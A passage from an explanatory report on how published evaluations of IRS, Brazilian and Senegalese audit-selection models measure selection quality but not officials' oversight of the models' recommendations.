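Published evaluations cover parts of this programme.

| Evaluation | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| IRS audit selection | Share of audits that change nothing | Whether the new models choose better than earlier methods |
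| IRS plan for its research audits | Audits without a change, compared with the number predicted; size of the changes | A finished process for validating the models |
| Test of Brazil's SISAM | Known errors among the highest-scored declarations | Errors in the green channel; what officers add |
| Senegal's audit experiment | Audits completed and evasion found, for inspectors' choices and the score's | Inspectors' review of the score |

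None of the four shows how many wrong recommendations officials caught, how many right ones they rejected, or how long faults lasted before they were corrected. They mostly measure the quality of selection, which is easier to calculate from ordinary records than the quality of oversight.

The IRS's main figure, the no-change rate, is the share of audits that end without a change to the return. It is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on the model that chose the return, any official who screened it and the examiner who audited it. IRS managers also told TIGTA that no-change audits tend to close sooner than others, so the rate for recent years may fall as the remaining audits finish. A new model could therefore look worse than the old one if the agency compares them too early.

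The plan for the research audits is more promising because it compares predicted with actual results for each way of choosing the sample. But according to updates on the web page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), IRS officials said in May 2025 that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

Some uses also lack a stated aim to test against. In its 2026 review, GAO found that the IRS did not always identify in its AI inventory how a tool would benefit the agency. Staff cuts also make testing harder. According to FedScoop, an IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because there might be nobody left to conduct the audits. An agency short of staff can still run the tests that use planted errors and prior decisions, since these need only closed files and a few hours of each reviewer's time.
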